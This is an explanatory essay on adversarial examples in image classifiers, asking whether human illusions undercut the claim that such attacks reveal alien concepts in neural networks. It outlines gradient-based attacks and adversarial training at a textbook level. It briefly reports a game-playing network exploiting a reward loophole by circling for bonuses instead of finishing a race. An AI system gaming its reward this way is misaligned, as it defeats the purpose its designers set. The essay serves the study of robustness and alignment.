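# Human illusions and manipulation as a reply to the claim that adversarial examples reveal alien concepts in AI

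## What do adversarial examples seem to show about a network's concepts?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and assigns a probability to each label on a fixed list, such as "panda", "gibbon" and "school bus". The best classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters on labelled photographs until the correct labels receive high probabilities. In 2014 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that a carefully chosen change to a picture, so slight that people hardly notice it, can make a network give a wrong label, often with near certainty. If a faint pattern can make a network label a bird as a bicycle, perhaps the network learned something other than what a bird is, even though it labels almost every ordinary bird correctly.

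An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, usually slightly, so that a model misclassifies it while people's judgement of it stays the same. The change can be visible. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, leave people's judgement of the altered picture out of the definition, and count as a mistake any answer that differs from the label people gave the original. They wanted to test whether such pictures fool people too, which the first definition rules out. The two definitions are nearly the same if "people's judgement" means the one they reach with time to look.

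### One photograph, step by step

The best-known case, from 2015, uses a photograph of a panda. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, with three colour values per pixel, the photograph is a list of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. A standard network, trained only on ordinary images, labels it "panda".

Training reduces a network's loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient lists how fast the loss would rise if each parameter were increased slightly, and training moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. As Zack Davis (2024) explains in the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an attacker can instead keep the parameters fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the pixels. The attacker can then use this gradient to choose which pixel values to raise and which to lower so that "panda" becomes less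 probable.

Each slope may be tiny, but there are many of them. Suppose the attacker moves every value by the same small amount ε, up or down according to its slope. If the loss is roughly linear over that distance, it rises by about ε times the sum of the slopes' sizes. The effects of random noise of the same strength mostly cancel out, so the noise shifts the loss by only about ε times the square root of the sum of the squared slopes. With 150,528 slopes of equal size, the attack moves the loss about 388 times as far as the noise does. A faint change was enough to switch the panda's label to "gibbon". Elsayed and colleagues point out that this change was smaller than 1/255 of the range of a pixel value, too small for an ordinary image file to record. Even when it is magnified enough to see, people recognise no structure in it.

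To compare attacks, researchers fix a perturbation budget, the largest change an attacker may make under a stated norm. An L-infinity budget limits the change to each pixel value, and 4/255 is a common limit for photographs of this size. An L2 budget limits the overall length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing every pixel value in the panda photograph by 4/255 gives an L2 length of about 6. Davis puts the typical L2 distance between two different photographs of this size at about 130.

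A single step makes a crude attack. The usual method, projected gradient descent, takes many small ones. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, set out a rule that amounts to this:

new change = clip(old change + α × sign of the gradient)

Here α is the step size, and "clip" brings any pixel value outside the budget back within it. The attacker then recomputes the slopes and repeats the step. The attack is untargeted if any wrong answer will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a wrong answer beforehand, such as "school bus", and follows the slopes that raise its probability.

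The main defence, adversarial training, puts the attack inside the training procedure. Before each adjustment of the parameters, the program attacks the panda within the budget, keeps the label "panda" on the result, and adjusts the parameters to get that altered picture right. In symbols, it looks for the parameters θ that

minimise the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over permitted δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

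where x is an image, y its correct label, δ the change, f_θ the network and L the loss. The price is high. Ten attack steps per image make a round of training about nine times as expensive, by Bartoldson and colleagues' reckoning. If it works, the label "panda" holds still under every change within the budget. About pictures further away, this part of the training gives no direct guidance.

### From fragility to a different concept

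Davis describes the worry as follows. The makers think they have trained a machine to recognise birds, and it has actually learned a "squiggly alien set in imagespace", which takes in many obvious non-birds and leaves out many obvious birds. This is the concept-divergence inference, the step from a network's adversarial fragility to the conclusion that its concepts differ in kind from human ones. Written out, it runs:

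1. On ordinary images the network's labels agree with people's almost everywhere.
2. Very close to those images lie others that people find unchanged and that the network labels as something wildly different.
3. Two classifiers that part so widely over such images do not sort by the same category.

Conclusion: what the network learned is a different category, which overlaps with ours on ordinary cases.

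The first two premises hold for standard networks. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) examines a standard network that correctly labels 94.78% of test pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images in ten classes. Its accuracy falls to zero under attack with an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

The argument depends on its third premise, which is less obvious than it looks. Davis recounts an experiment in which Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in a high-dimensional space. After a million training examples, the network made no mistakes in ten million trials. Yet its boundary was an ellipsoid with most of its axes the wrong length, so parts of it lay inside the inner sphere or outside the outer one. Misclassified points therefore existed,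 though random testing would almost never find one. The network is best described as having learned the distinction between "inner" and "outer" roughly, not as having learned a different concept. In a space with so many dimensions, a rough fit leaves room for error in many directions.

Another experiment in the same essay supports the opposite conclusion. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues trained a network only on adversarial examples. In effect, pictures of birds altered to register as bicycles were labeled "bicycle", and vice versa. The network then did well on unaltered pictures, so the faint patterns carry real information about what a photograph shows, which people do not use. This may also be why an attack on one network often works on another. To the extent that a network relies on such patterns, it identifies birds by something that merely occurs with them in photographs.

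Salvatore and colleagues make the most ambitious version of this inference. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a network assigned the picture to a class such as "cat" with more than 90% probability. They repeated this many times and measured how many independent directions the resulting pictures varied in. The pictures varied in about 3,060 of a possible 3,072 directions for the standard CIFAR-10 network, while real photographs of one class vary in about 10 to 20. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so they conclude that the network classifies exponentially more pictures as cats than people do. Adversarial examples would then be expected, because a set that nearly fills the space passes close to every picture in it. They found the same in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, where a string of gibberish picked out as large a set as "a photo of a bedroom".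 Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had sets of lower dimension, but even the most robust came to about 250 on the measure that gives 10 for photographs.

The comparison is somewhat uneven because it sets every picture a network accepts as a cat against only photographs that exist. People also accept drawings of cats and cats seen through heavy static, and the study has no estimate of that larger set. Even so, the network classes the pictures it accepts as cats with high confidence, though nearly all of them look like noise to people.

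### The 2018 exchange, and the record since

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher known for work on training AI from human feedback, disagreed about whether more training could remove such errors in a 2018 online exchange, which Davis quotes. Yudkowsky expected gradient-based training to leave "weird squiggles in the learned function that adversarial examples expose in current nets". By this he meant inputs that resemble the training data but break the labelling its makers intended. He expected them to remain even with all the computing power the universe could supply. Christiano guessed that a network needs more capacity, and hence more data, to get every altered picture right than to get most of them right. Given enough of both, he thought adversarial training would probably work. He asked whether Yudkowsky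 wanted to make the opposite prediction.

Christiano's view is that a fragile network has a coarse version of something like our concept. But Yudkowsky thinks the training method itself leaves faults that more training of the same kind will not fix.

Looking back in 2024, Davis leaned towards Christiano's view but was careful not to call the problem solved. Davis cited a classifier of handwritten digits that Aleksander Madry and colleagues had adversarially trained. To fool it, an attacker had to change an image much more, and in ways that people can recognize, such as erasing part of the loop of a 9 to make a 4 or a 7. Davis also cited an experiment in which attacks on adversarially trained networks changed people's answers too.

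Adversarial examples remain an unsolved problem. Bartoldson and colleagues tested something close to Christiano's guess by training many networks of different sizes on up to hundreds of millions of synthetic pictures. Scale helped, and their best model reached 73.71% under attack on CIFAR-10, against about 71% before. But the trend they fitted flattens out near 90%, and getting to human level would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. They estimate that people also get only about 90% of the attacked pictures right, because the attack has really changed what some of the pictures show. A plateau at 90% would therefore not in itself count against the network's concepts, though the human estimate is uncertain. It rests on three raters from the research team and on the assumption that they would have matched the network wherever it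 was right. Christiano seems to have been right about the direction, but present methods need so much computation that Yudkowsky's pessimism about feasible amounts of computing has held up better than the optimism of 2018.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 186 adversarially trained models from the public leaderboard RobustBench, the newest from 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 model labels 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly and 75.28% under attack at 8/255, so an attack can still make it mislabel roughly a fifth of the pictures it gets right. On ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the best models label about 64% correctly under attack at 4/255. The figures under attack are upper limits, since a stronger attack could lower them. The adversarially trained models are also less accurate on unaltered pictures than standard networks of the same or a related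 design, by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

### Why a wrong boundary matters for alignment

A classifier used only on ordinary photographs can have a bad boundary and do little harm, because its errors lie where photographs rarely fall. Such errors matter more for alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, when a system searches for whatever scores highest on a learned concept. If the score is the true value plus an error, a hard search tends to find places where a large error raises the score. In the procedure of Salvatore and colleagues, a search that climbs towards "cat" from a random start usually produces static. A search for a "harmless plan" could similarly produce a plan that scores well but isn't harmless. Davis argues that a function that judges actions correctly in virtually every natural case is still unsafe as the guide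 for an enormous search through unnatural ones.

Christiano's answer in 2018 was to train on the strange inputs that the system generates, and to continue as those inputs change. Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on alignment, raised a difficulty in the discussion under *Ironing Out the Squiggles*. Adversarial training requires knowing which attacks to expect and having correct labels for the attacked inputs. For images, the perturbation budget defines the expected attacks, and the labels come from assuming that any image within 8/255 of a panda still shows a panda. We have no such distance for judging whether an outcome is good. Asking people about each case is slow, and their judgements may also have adversarial examples.

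### Imperfect or alien

The conclusion that the network's category is "different" could mean that its concept is imperfect or that it is alien. An imperfect concept tracks the same category as people's, with errors of a kind that people also make. An alien concept has a boundary that differs from people's in ways that no person's does. The number of errors does not determine which kind of concept a network has. For example, a network that mistakes distant birds for aeroplanes more often than people do has an imperfect concept of a bird. If a network classifies photographs more accurately than people but also classifies static as a bird, its concept is alien, at least for pictures of that kind.

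Experiments can help distinguish an imperfect concept from an alien one. Researchers can show the same pictures to a network and a group of people, then compare how well the network's answers and the other people's answers predict one person's. The other people's score is the human agreement ceiling, the most one can demand of a model. A network with an imperfect concept should answer like another member of the group, possibly a poor one, while a network with an alien concept will go wrong on pictures about which people agree and feel sure.

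Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, ran a test of this kind on adversarially trained ImageNet networks. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which one network confidently assigned to one class and another network to a different class. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each of the four networks used to make the pictures matched individual people's choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority answer of other people matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks had to average 50%, because when two networks disagree on a two-way choice, exactly one of them matches each person's answer. The result is still informative because none of the four did better than the others. Better evidence comes from 17 other adversarially trained networks that were not used to make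 the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

By that measure these networks are not ordinary members of the group, which suggests, but does not prove, that their concepts are alien for pictures far from any photograph. The researchers chose the pictures because networks disagreed about them, and made no matching selection of pictures that people disagree about. No one can yet compute the gradient of a person's judgement with respect to what is on the screen, so researchers have not been able to search a human concept for faults the way they search a network's. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that individual people may have hidden weaknesses too. The human-error reply starts from that possibility. If people are also fragile, a network can be fragile and still have the human concept, though imperfectly.

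## What does the reply from human error claim, and what would it prove?

The human-error reply is that people are fragile too. Written out, it runs:

1. People have human concepts.
2. People make mistakes in applying those concepts, and other people can cause the mistakes on purpose.
3. So someone can have a human concept and still be open to such mistakes.

Conclusion: an attacker's success against a network does not show that the network lacks the human concept.

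The first premise is true by definition, and the second is hard to deny. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make one look longer than the other. *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (Buckner 2021) describes experiments on "choice blindness", in which people choose something and the experimenter then distracts them and hands them something else. Most of them readily explain why they picked it, often without noticing the switch. No one concludes from these errors that people lack the concept of length or don't know what a choice is.

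The conclusion follows, but it weakens the concept-divergence inference less than it may seem to. That inference relies on the premise that two classifiers do not sort by the same category if they disagree wildly over images that people find unchanged, not merely on the fact that networks err. To refute this premise, the reply needs people who share a concept and still disagree wildly over one image. One famous case is a photograph of a dress that some people see as blue and black and others as white and gold. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, attribute the split to different expectations about how the dress is lit. Both groups plainly have the concept of blue. But this is one odd photograph, and nobody has shown how to divide viewers like this over any chosen picture by altering it slightly.

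### How a concept survives its errors

We say that a person who mistakes a distant fox for a dog still has the concept of a dog. If a concept meant whatever triggers it, that person would instead have the concept "dog or distant fox" and would be right about the fox, so nobody could ever misapply a concept. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) treats it as a problem that any theory of representation has to face. Teleosemantic theories answer it by tying content to function. The thought means "dog" because its function is to pick out dogs, and it fails at that function when a fox triggers it.

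A network could get such a job from its training. If its makers trained the "panda" output on pandas, then it means panda, and a panda labelled "gibbon" is an ordinary mistake. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) sets out a different view, on which an output's meaning depends on how the system is disposed to respond. On this view, if the system no longer labels a stop sign as a stop sign once it has a few bits of tape on it, the system has not misclassified the sign, and the tape has revealed that the system was tracking some other property that usually goes together with being a stop sign.

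The human-error reply is strongest against the purest form of the concept-divergence inference, which concludes that a system lacks the right concept because it responds to the wrong thing. By the same rule, someone who mistakes a fox for a dog never had the concept of a dog. If we want to say that people make mistakes, we must allow that a system can respond to the wrong thing and still have the right concept.

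The functional view has its own weakness: it attributes concepts too easily. A network that mislabels half the birds it is shown was still trained to label birds, so on this view it has the concept. But knowing what its "bird" output is for tells us little about what it will classify as a bird, and we need to know that to distinguish an imperfect concept from an alien one.

In a related defence of imperfect concepts, Tyler Burge argued in 1979 that people can think with a concept they only partly understand. Abath (2020) tries to clarify this view in *Incomplete understanding of concepts and knowing in part what something is*. In Burge's example, a patient believes that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. Arthritis is by definition a disease of the joints, yet we take the patient to have a false belief about arthritis and not a true belief about something else, partly because he will accept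 the doctor's correction. A trained classifier doesn't defer to anyone in this way, and its labels stay the same until someone retrains it. So Burge's argument shows that imperfect concepts are possible, but it does not show that a network has one.

### Three claims in the same words

"People can be fooled too" can express at least three claims. The bare claim is that fragility by itself proves nothing about whether a concept is human. The same-kind claim is that networks are fragile in the same way people are. The no-worse claim is that networks are no more fragile than people.

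The bare claim, that someone with human concepts can still be fooled, is nearly trivial, since a single fallible person establishes it. But it is relevant to *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), which argues that adversarial attacks would be impossible if networks had learned all and only human concepts. People are a counterexample if "attack" covers any deliberate deception. If it covers only tiny changes that nobody notices, someone would first have to test whether such changes work on people.

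For his stated purpose, Buckner needs only the bare claim. He answers four criticisms of deep learning, that networks need too much data, break on adversarial examples, cannot be interpreted, and exploit loopholes in their reward, and he states that he is not trying to establish a deep similarity between networks and human cognition. He objects to "anthropofabulation", the practice of judging nonhuman performance against an inflated picture of what people can do. Psychologists have made a similar mistake with animals, for example by comparing children tested on a caregiver's lap with chimpanzees tested with a stranger behind Plexiglas.

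By the end, however, Buckner concludes that an unbiased assessment would score people and networks similarly on all four counts, which comes close to the no-worse claim. The evidence on adversarial examples does not support so strong a conclusion. Buckner cites the experiment of Elsayed and colleagues, which he calls still controversial, and one by Zhou and Firestone in which people who chose from a list of labels could often tell which one a network had given to a nonsense image. He also draws on the finding of Ilyas and colleagues that the faint patterns carry real information, and suggests that the network's answers may not be mistakes at all, but that is a different defence. He does not compare how large a change is needed to overturn a person's answer with how large a change is needed to overturn a network's.

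Others claim directly that illusions and adversarial examples are the same kind of error. Wiyatno and colleagues write that illusions arise by "precisely the same mechanism" as adversarial examples, because both involve inputs unlike those that natural scenes produce. A forum essay, *Optical Illusions are Out of Distribution Errors*, similarly argues that the visual system summarises a scene using assumptions that usually hold, and that an illusion is a picture that breaks one of them.

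This explanation is too broad, since any system that learned from one sort of input will probably go wrong on another, whatever its concepts are. It also doesn't fit the experiment with concentric spheres, where the misclassified points lay exactly on the two spheres that the training points came from, so they were not unnatural inputs in this sense. Wiyatno and colleagues don't go on to make the no-worse claim. They suggest that engineers might borrow from whatever makes people invulnerable to such images under normal viewing.

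Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who has worked on experiments of this kind with people, has stronger evidence for the same-kind claim. In the talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, he argues that the results suggest surprisingly close correspondences between networks and the brain. But changes of the size he showed the audience biased people's choices by only about 2 to 3%, while a small change can make a classifier output almost any label. If both findings are right, the same-kind claim could be true and the no-worse claim false.

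Even the claim that human illusions and adversarial examples are the same kind of error is disputed. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) calls human adversarial vulnerability a myth, partly on the ground that illusions do not meet the definition of adversarial examples. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reanalysed data from an earlier study, ran new experiments, and found that people and networks agreed only weakly about adversarial images, and that the agreement depended heavily on how the experimenters set up the task.

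### The reply as a question of likelihoods

It helps to ask how far an attacker's success should change anyone's mind. That depends on how much more probable the success is if the network's concept is alien than if it is imperfect. By Bayes's rule,

odds of "alien" afterwards = odds of "alien" before × P(observation if alien) / P(observation if imperfect)

Suppose, for illustration, that a concept is equally likely to be alien or imperfect, and that the probability of fragility is 0.95 if it is alien and 0.3 if it is imperfect. Observing fragility then raises the probability that the concept is alien from 0.5 to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.3) = 0.76.

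The human-error reply disputes the 0.3 probability of finding fragility in a system that has the human concept imperfectly. People have the concept and are fragile, so we should not be surprised if such a system is too. If this raises the 0.3 to 0.9, the probability of "alien" is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.9), or about 0.51.

Someone who began with a probability of 0.2 for "alien" would go up to 0.44 on the first set of numbers, but only to 0.21, about where they started, on the second. The reply can therefore show that adversarial examples are little evidence for alien concepts without giving any evidence that networks share ours.

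A network's agreement with people on ordinary pictures is weaker evidence of shared concepts than it may seem. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) connects this problem to a puzzle from Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before a certain future date or blue after it. Every emerald anyone has examined so far is both green and grue, so two people could agree about all of them while using different concepts. W. V. Quine responded that evolution has shaped people to notice some similarities and not others, which gives us some reason to expect that other people mean green. We have no such reason with a network, which did not evolve with us.

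Raising the number from 0.3 to 0.9 is also generous if people are the only evidence. Human brains are all built in much the same way, and their errors show that a human concept can be fragile, but not that systems with human concepts usually are. Geometry may provide a better reason for raising the number. In November 2014, soon after the discovery of adversarial examples, the statistician Cosma Shalizi presented the slides published as *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*. He draws the concept-divergence inference, concluding that the features people perceive must be very different from the network's, and then asks what adversarial examples for people would look like.

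The slides also include a suggestion from the audience that the weakness might be generic in very high dimensions, because most of the volume of a solid body there lies close to its surface. In an ordinary ball, the outermost 1% of the radius contains about 3% of the volume. In a ball of 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 picture, the share is 1 − 0.99^3072, which is practically all of it. If categories were regions of this kind, most pictures would lie near a boundary, whatever concept the category represented. Real photographs are not spread evenly through such a region, so the argument gives a reason to expect fragility but doesn't prove it. Still, it would make fragility weak evidence of an alien concept even if humans had no illusions.

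### A more specific observation

"Fragility" describes only roughly what attackers have done to standard networks. They can steer a network to nearly any wrong answer they choose by making changes that people do not see, and the altered pictures appear to leave people's own answers unchanged. A commenter under *Optical Illusions are Out of Distribution Errors* raised much the same point. The commenter asked why, if illusions and adversarial examples have one cause, attacks produce seemingly arbitrary errors while illusions produce a small set of errors that are easy to interpret. The commenter also asked why some attacks are so hard to detect when most illusions are easy to catch. The essay's author answered that many adversarial pictures work on only one model, that many illusions work on only some people, and that people can move around a picture and look again. These points help explain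 why people recover from illusions, but they don't really explain why an attacker can choose which wrong answer the network gives.

Suppose the specific observation has a probability of 0.6 if the concept is alien and 0.2 if it is imperfect. These numbers replace the earlier ones because the specific observation already includes fragility. Both are lower than before because a more detailed observation is less probable on either hypothesis. The probability of "alien" is then 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75, almost what it was before anyone mentioned human error. Pointing to the Müller-Lyer illusion does not raise the 0.2, because only human errors that fit the specific description could do that.

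The claim that no person is affected is the least secure part of the description, because a crude test can miss an effect. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, studied garbled audio that a speech-recognition program accepts as commands. Nobody could transcribe it, so earlier researchers had concluded that people hear it as noise. Lepori and Firestone ran five experiments with easier tasks, recruiting 100 people for each. People could tell the clips from the same clips played backwards, supply the last word of a familiar phrase, and solve simple sums posed in the garbled speech. Similarly, *Ironing Out the Squiggles* suggests that perhaps we cannot imagine a tiny change to a picture overturning our own perception only because we have not known which changes to imagine.

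Suppose the test of people is so crude that it would often record "no effect" even if they shared the network's weakness. The probability of the observation given an imperfect concept might then rise from 0.2 to 0.4. The probability given an alien concept can stay at 0.6, because people were unlikely to respond in that case anyway. The updated probability that the concept is alien is then 0.6.

| Observation | Probability if alien | Probability if imperfect | "Alien" afterwards, from even odds |
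|---|---|---|---|
| Fragility, before the reply | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.76 |
| Fragility, after the reply | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.51 |
| Invisible change, any target, no person affected | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| The same, with a crude test of people | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.60 |

### Does the reply excuse any error whatever?

If a classifier labelled every bird photographed on a Tuesday as a teapot, its maker could point out that people make mistakes too. If that is a good defence here, it is a good defence of any behaviour, and no behaviour could count as evidence of an alien concept.

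The objection is correct about the bare claim, which is compatible with every possible pattern of errors. This is a fault only when someone uses the claim to dismiss a particular pattern, rather than just to block a bad inference. The objection in this form does not apply to the same-kind claim, which can turn out to be false. That claim implies that people make errors like the network's, so it would be false of a network that misidentified birds only on Tuesdays, because people don't make that error.

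Whether a human error is "like" a network's then depends largely on how broadly the error is described. Almost any network error has a human counterpart if the description is as broad as "gets unusual inputs wrong", but none does if it is narrow enough, since no person has ever called that particular panda a gibbon. Defenders of networks will be tempted to describe errors broadly and critics to describe them narrowly. The narrow approach is close to what Buckner means by anthropofabulation.

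Buckner's account of reward loopholes seems to describe what humans and machines share at about the right level of generality. A network learning to play a boat-racing game learned to turn in tight circles, collecting bonuses indefinitely without finishing the race. Players of *Fallout 4* have spent twelve hours at a time building and dismantling copper statues because each one earns a little experience. In both cases a repeatable trick raises the score and bypasses the point of the game. That description excludes plenty of behaviour but fits both the players and the network, and we do not infer that the players misunderstood the game. An equally close match for adversarial examples would be a slight change to a picture that leads most people to a wrong answer chosen beforehand, even when they have time to look. Buckner's discussion of adversarial examples includes no such case.

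### Are "imperfect" and "alien" only ends of a scale?

Another objection is that all of this assumes a sharp division between human and alien concepts, which may not exist. A network's "bird" might depend partly on beaks and wings and partly on faint patterns that no person uses, in which case how alien it is would be a matter of degree. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* presents the evidence this way, reporting that networks learn both human and non-human concepts.

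This is probably right as a description of networks, but it changes the reasoning less than one might expect. We can replace the two hypotheses with three, in which none, half or all of the concept depends on non-human patterns. If the three start out equally probable, the expected share that depends on such patterns is 0.5. If bare fragility has probabilities of 0.9, 0.925 and 0.95 on the three hypotheses, observing it raises the expected share only to 0.51. If the specific observation has probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, it raises the share to 0.67. These numbers are also illustrative, but they show that the reply can still neutralise the coarse observation and that the specific one still counts as evidence.

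The picture of a scale is misleading if the scale runs from good concepts to bad ones. Buckner takes seriously the possibility that some of the patterns networks use are real features of the world that people cannot perceive. A network that relied on them could have an alien concept and still sort birds more accurately than we do. Other patterns may be artefacts, which Buckner compares to lens flare. Flare in a photograph is a good sign of a bright light nearby, but it was produced by the lens and was not part of the scene. Both kinds of pattern can help a network predict labels, so we cannot tell from its accuracy on ordinary photographs which kind it has learned.

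## Are optical illusions adversarial examples?

The human-error reply usually starts from optical illusions, so its strength depends largely on whether an illusion is the same sort of error as a panda labelled "gibbon". In *Knowledge in perception and illusion*, the psychologist Richard Gregory (1997) limited the word "illusion" to systematic differences between what people perceive and what simple instruments such as rulers and light meters measure. His explanation of many illusions goes back to Hermann von Helmholtz, who in the nineteenth century described seeing as unconscious inference. The image at the back of the eye is flat, and a small object nearby can produce the same image as a large one far away, so the brain fills in what is missing using assumptions about the world that it has learned or inherited. Those assumptions usually lead to the right guess, and these illusions occur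 when a scene breaks one of them.

Gregory's most striking case is the hollow mask. The inside of the mask looks like an ordinary face bulging outwards, because people expect faces to be convex, as they nearly always are. This expectation overrides the shading and even the difference between the two eyes' views, until the viewer comes within a metre or so. Knowing that the mask is hollow doesn't remove the illusion. Gregory concluded that the knowledge people use to see is largely separate from the knowledge they use to think.

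### The checker shadow and the Müller-Lyer lines

Edward Adelson's checker shadow is a drawing of a chequered floor on which a cylinder casts a shadow. Square A is a dark square in full light and square B is a light square in the shadow. On the page they are exactly the same grey, but B looks much lighter.

The light that reaches the eye from a surface depends on how much light falls on it and what share the surface reflects. Suppose the light squares reflect 60% and the dark ones 30%, and the shadow halves the light. If 100 units fall on A, a dark square in full light, it reflects 30. Only 50 units fall on B, a light square in shadow, so it also reflects 30. The amount of reflected light is therefore not enough to work out the colour of a square, because it depends on both the lighting and the paint. Adelson's explanation, on the website of the Perceptual Science Group @ MIT, lists other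 clues that the visual system uses, all of which suggest that B is light paint in shadow. B is lighter than its neighbours, which usually means light paint. The shadow has a soft edge, as shadows often do, while edges in paint tend to be sharp. Where four squares meet in an X, the edges are usually changes in paint.

The Müller-Lyer illusion is harder to explain. One of two equal lines has fins folded back over it, as on an arrow, and the other has fins that open away from it. The line with the open fins looks longer. Gregory noticed that these figures are perspective drawings of corners. The folded fins match the outside corner of a house, which juts towards the viewer, and the open fins match the far corner of a room. When two objects form images of the same size in the eye, their actual sizes are proportional to their distances, so a line that the brain treats as 10% further away should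 look about 10% longer. In support of this, Gregory reports that the distortion disappears when people see real corners in depth.

In *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, Amir and Firestone (2025) dispute that only some cultures see the illusion, and they present evidence against the idea that people learn it from buildings. The effect survives when curves replace the straight lines, or when there are no lines at all. It also appears in people born blind who later gain their sight. Researchers rewarded guppies raised in a tank of gravel and plants for swimming to the longer of two lines, and the fish then chose the line with open fins. The assumption might come from nature instead. Howe and Purves scanned outdoor scenes with a laser and found that when a line with open fins matched part of a scene, the line's physical source tended to be longer. Amir and Firestone don't commit themselves to this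 account, and they stress that the field has no agreed explanation. Some rival theories attribute the illusion only to the loss of fine detail early in vision, without any assumption about the world.

The idea of a broken assumption describes the checker shadow well, but its application to the Müller-Lyer lines is contested. Gregory did not apply it to every illusion. He attributed the café wall illusion, in which level rows of tiles look like wedges, to a disturbance of the signals from the eye.

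### The case for a shared kind of failure

If good rules produce illusions when applied to unusual pictures, a network that has learned similar rules should have illusions too. There is some evidence of this. *Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) surveys experiments in which image classifiers, trained only to recognise objects in photographs, responded to brightness and size illusions somewhat as people do. The explanations it discusses include that people and networks must both make the most of limited input, and that photographs contain the same regularities that shaped human vision.

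Researchers also use the two kinds of error in similar ways. Illusions have taught psychologists so much about how vision works that some of the techniques involved earned the nickname "the psychologists' microelectrode", as Wiyatno and colleagues recall. Adversarial examples can reveal which features a network depends on. In the comments on *Optical Illusions are Out of Distribution Errors*, the essay's author suggests that an illusion is stronger the more useful the underlying generalisation has been, and that it should vanish once the misleading context is gone. For example, squares A and B from the checker shadow illusion look alike on a plain background.

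Illusions are therefore a fair comparison for the errors networks make on visibly unusual pictures. Felix Wichmann and Robert Geirhos describe such errors in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*. Standard networks typically got 70 to 80% of ordinary photographs right, but mostly fell below 20% on pictures that showed objects from awkward angles chosen by an algorithm. People find those pictures easy, but the networks' failure at least resembles the hollow mask illusion, since the view breaks an expectation.

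An altered picture of a panda differs from an optical illusion because people see nothing unusual in it. Anyone who still wants to compare the two has to say that the picture is unusual in features only the network uses. But then people and networks disagree about which pictures are ordinary, which is already much of the conclusion of the concept-divergence inference.

### The crocodile conjecture

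Wichmann and Geirhos reject the comparison outright, because the formal definition of an adversarial example lets the attacker start from any image and pick any wrong label. The definition limits only the size of the change, and that limit has to be tight because a large enough change can turn one picture into another.

In their example, they made ResNet-50, a standard network, label a photograph of bananas as a baseball, a power drill or an African crocodile by changing each pixel value by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is less than two-thirds of the common L-infinity limit of 4/255.

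The familiar kinds of human error don't fit this pattern. Hard images are simply difficult, including the unaltered photographs in the well-known collection "Natural Adversarial Examples". Ambiguous images, such as the drawing that looks like a duck or a rabbit, support two readings because of what is in them. Illusions depend on a particular arrangement, such as the notched discs that suggest a triangle or the wire cube that seems to flip. Wichmann and Geirhos know of no illusion that is an adversarial example, though they allow that if people did have adversarial examples, these might count as a new kind of illusion.

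| Kind of picture | Example | Works from any starting picture? | Maker free to choose the wrong answer? | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | An unmodified photograph that invites mistakes | No | No | None |
| Ambiguous | Duck-rabbit drawing | No | Only between the readings it contains | Not defined |
| Illusory | Müller-Lyer lines | No | No, each figure has its own error | Plainly visible fins |
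| Adversarial | Bananas labelled "crocodile" | Yes | Yes | At most 0.01 per pixel value |

The definition uses the same conditions that make adversarial examples worrying, so it isn't arbitrary, though one could complain that it settles the matter in advance. An illusion typically shifts a perceived length, shade or slant by some amount, and people looking at the Müller-Lyer figure still see two lines, whereas an attack on a network changes what the network identifies in the picture.

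Wichmann and Geirhos propose the "crocodile conjecture" that no change of at most 0.01 to each pixel value will make people classify the picture of bananas as a crocodile. They intend it as an example of a general claim that no tiny change can make people place an arbitrary picture in an arbitrary other category. They admit that, strictly, nobody knows whether this is true, and say they would "love to be proven wrong". They write that a convincing refutation would require people to choose between "banana" and "crocodile", with the picture shown at the centre of gaze for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds and no pixel value changed by more than 0.01.

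The conjecture doesn't specify how many people would have to answer "crocodile" to refute it. If 3% of viewers gave that answer for the altered bananas and 1% for the originals, the change would have had an effect, but hardly the one the conjecture rules out. If most viewers answered "crocodile", that would plainly refute it. Experimenters have since searched for small changes that sway people, though usually under easier conditions than these.

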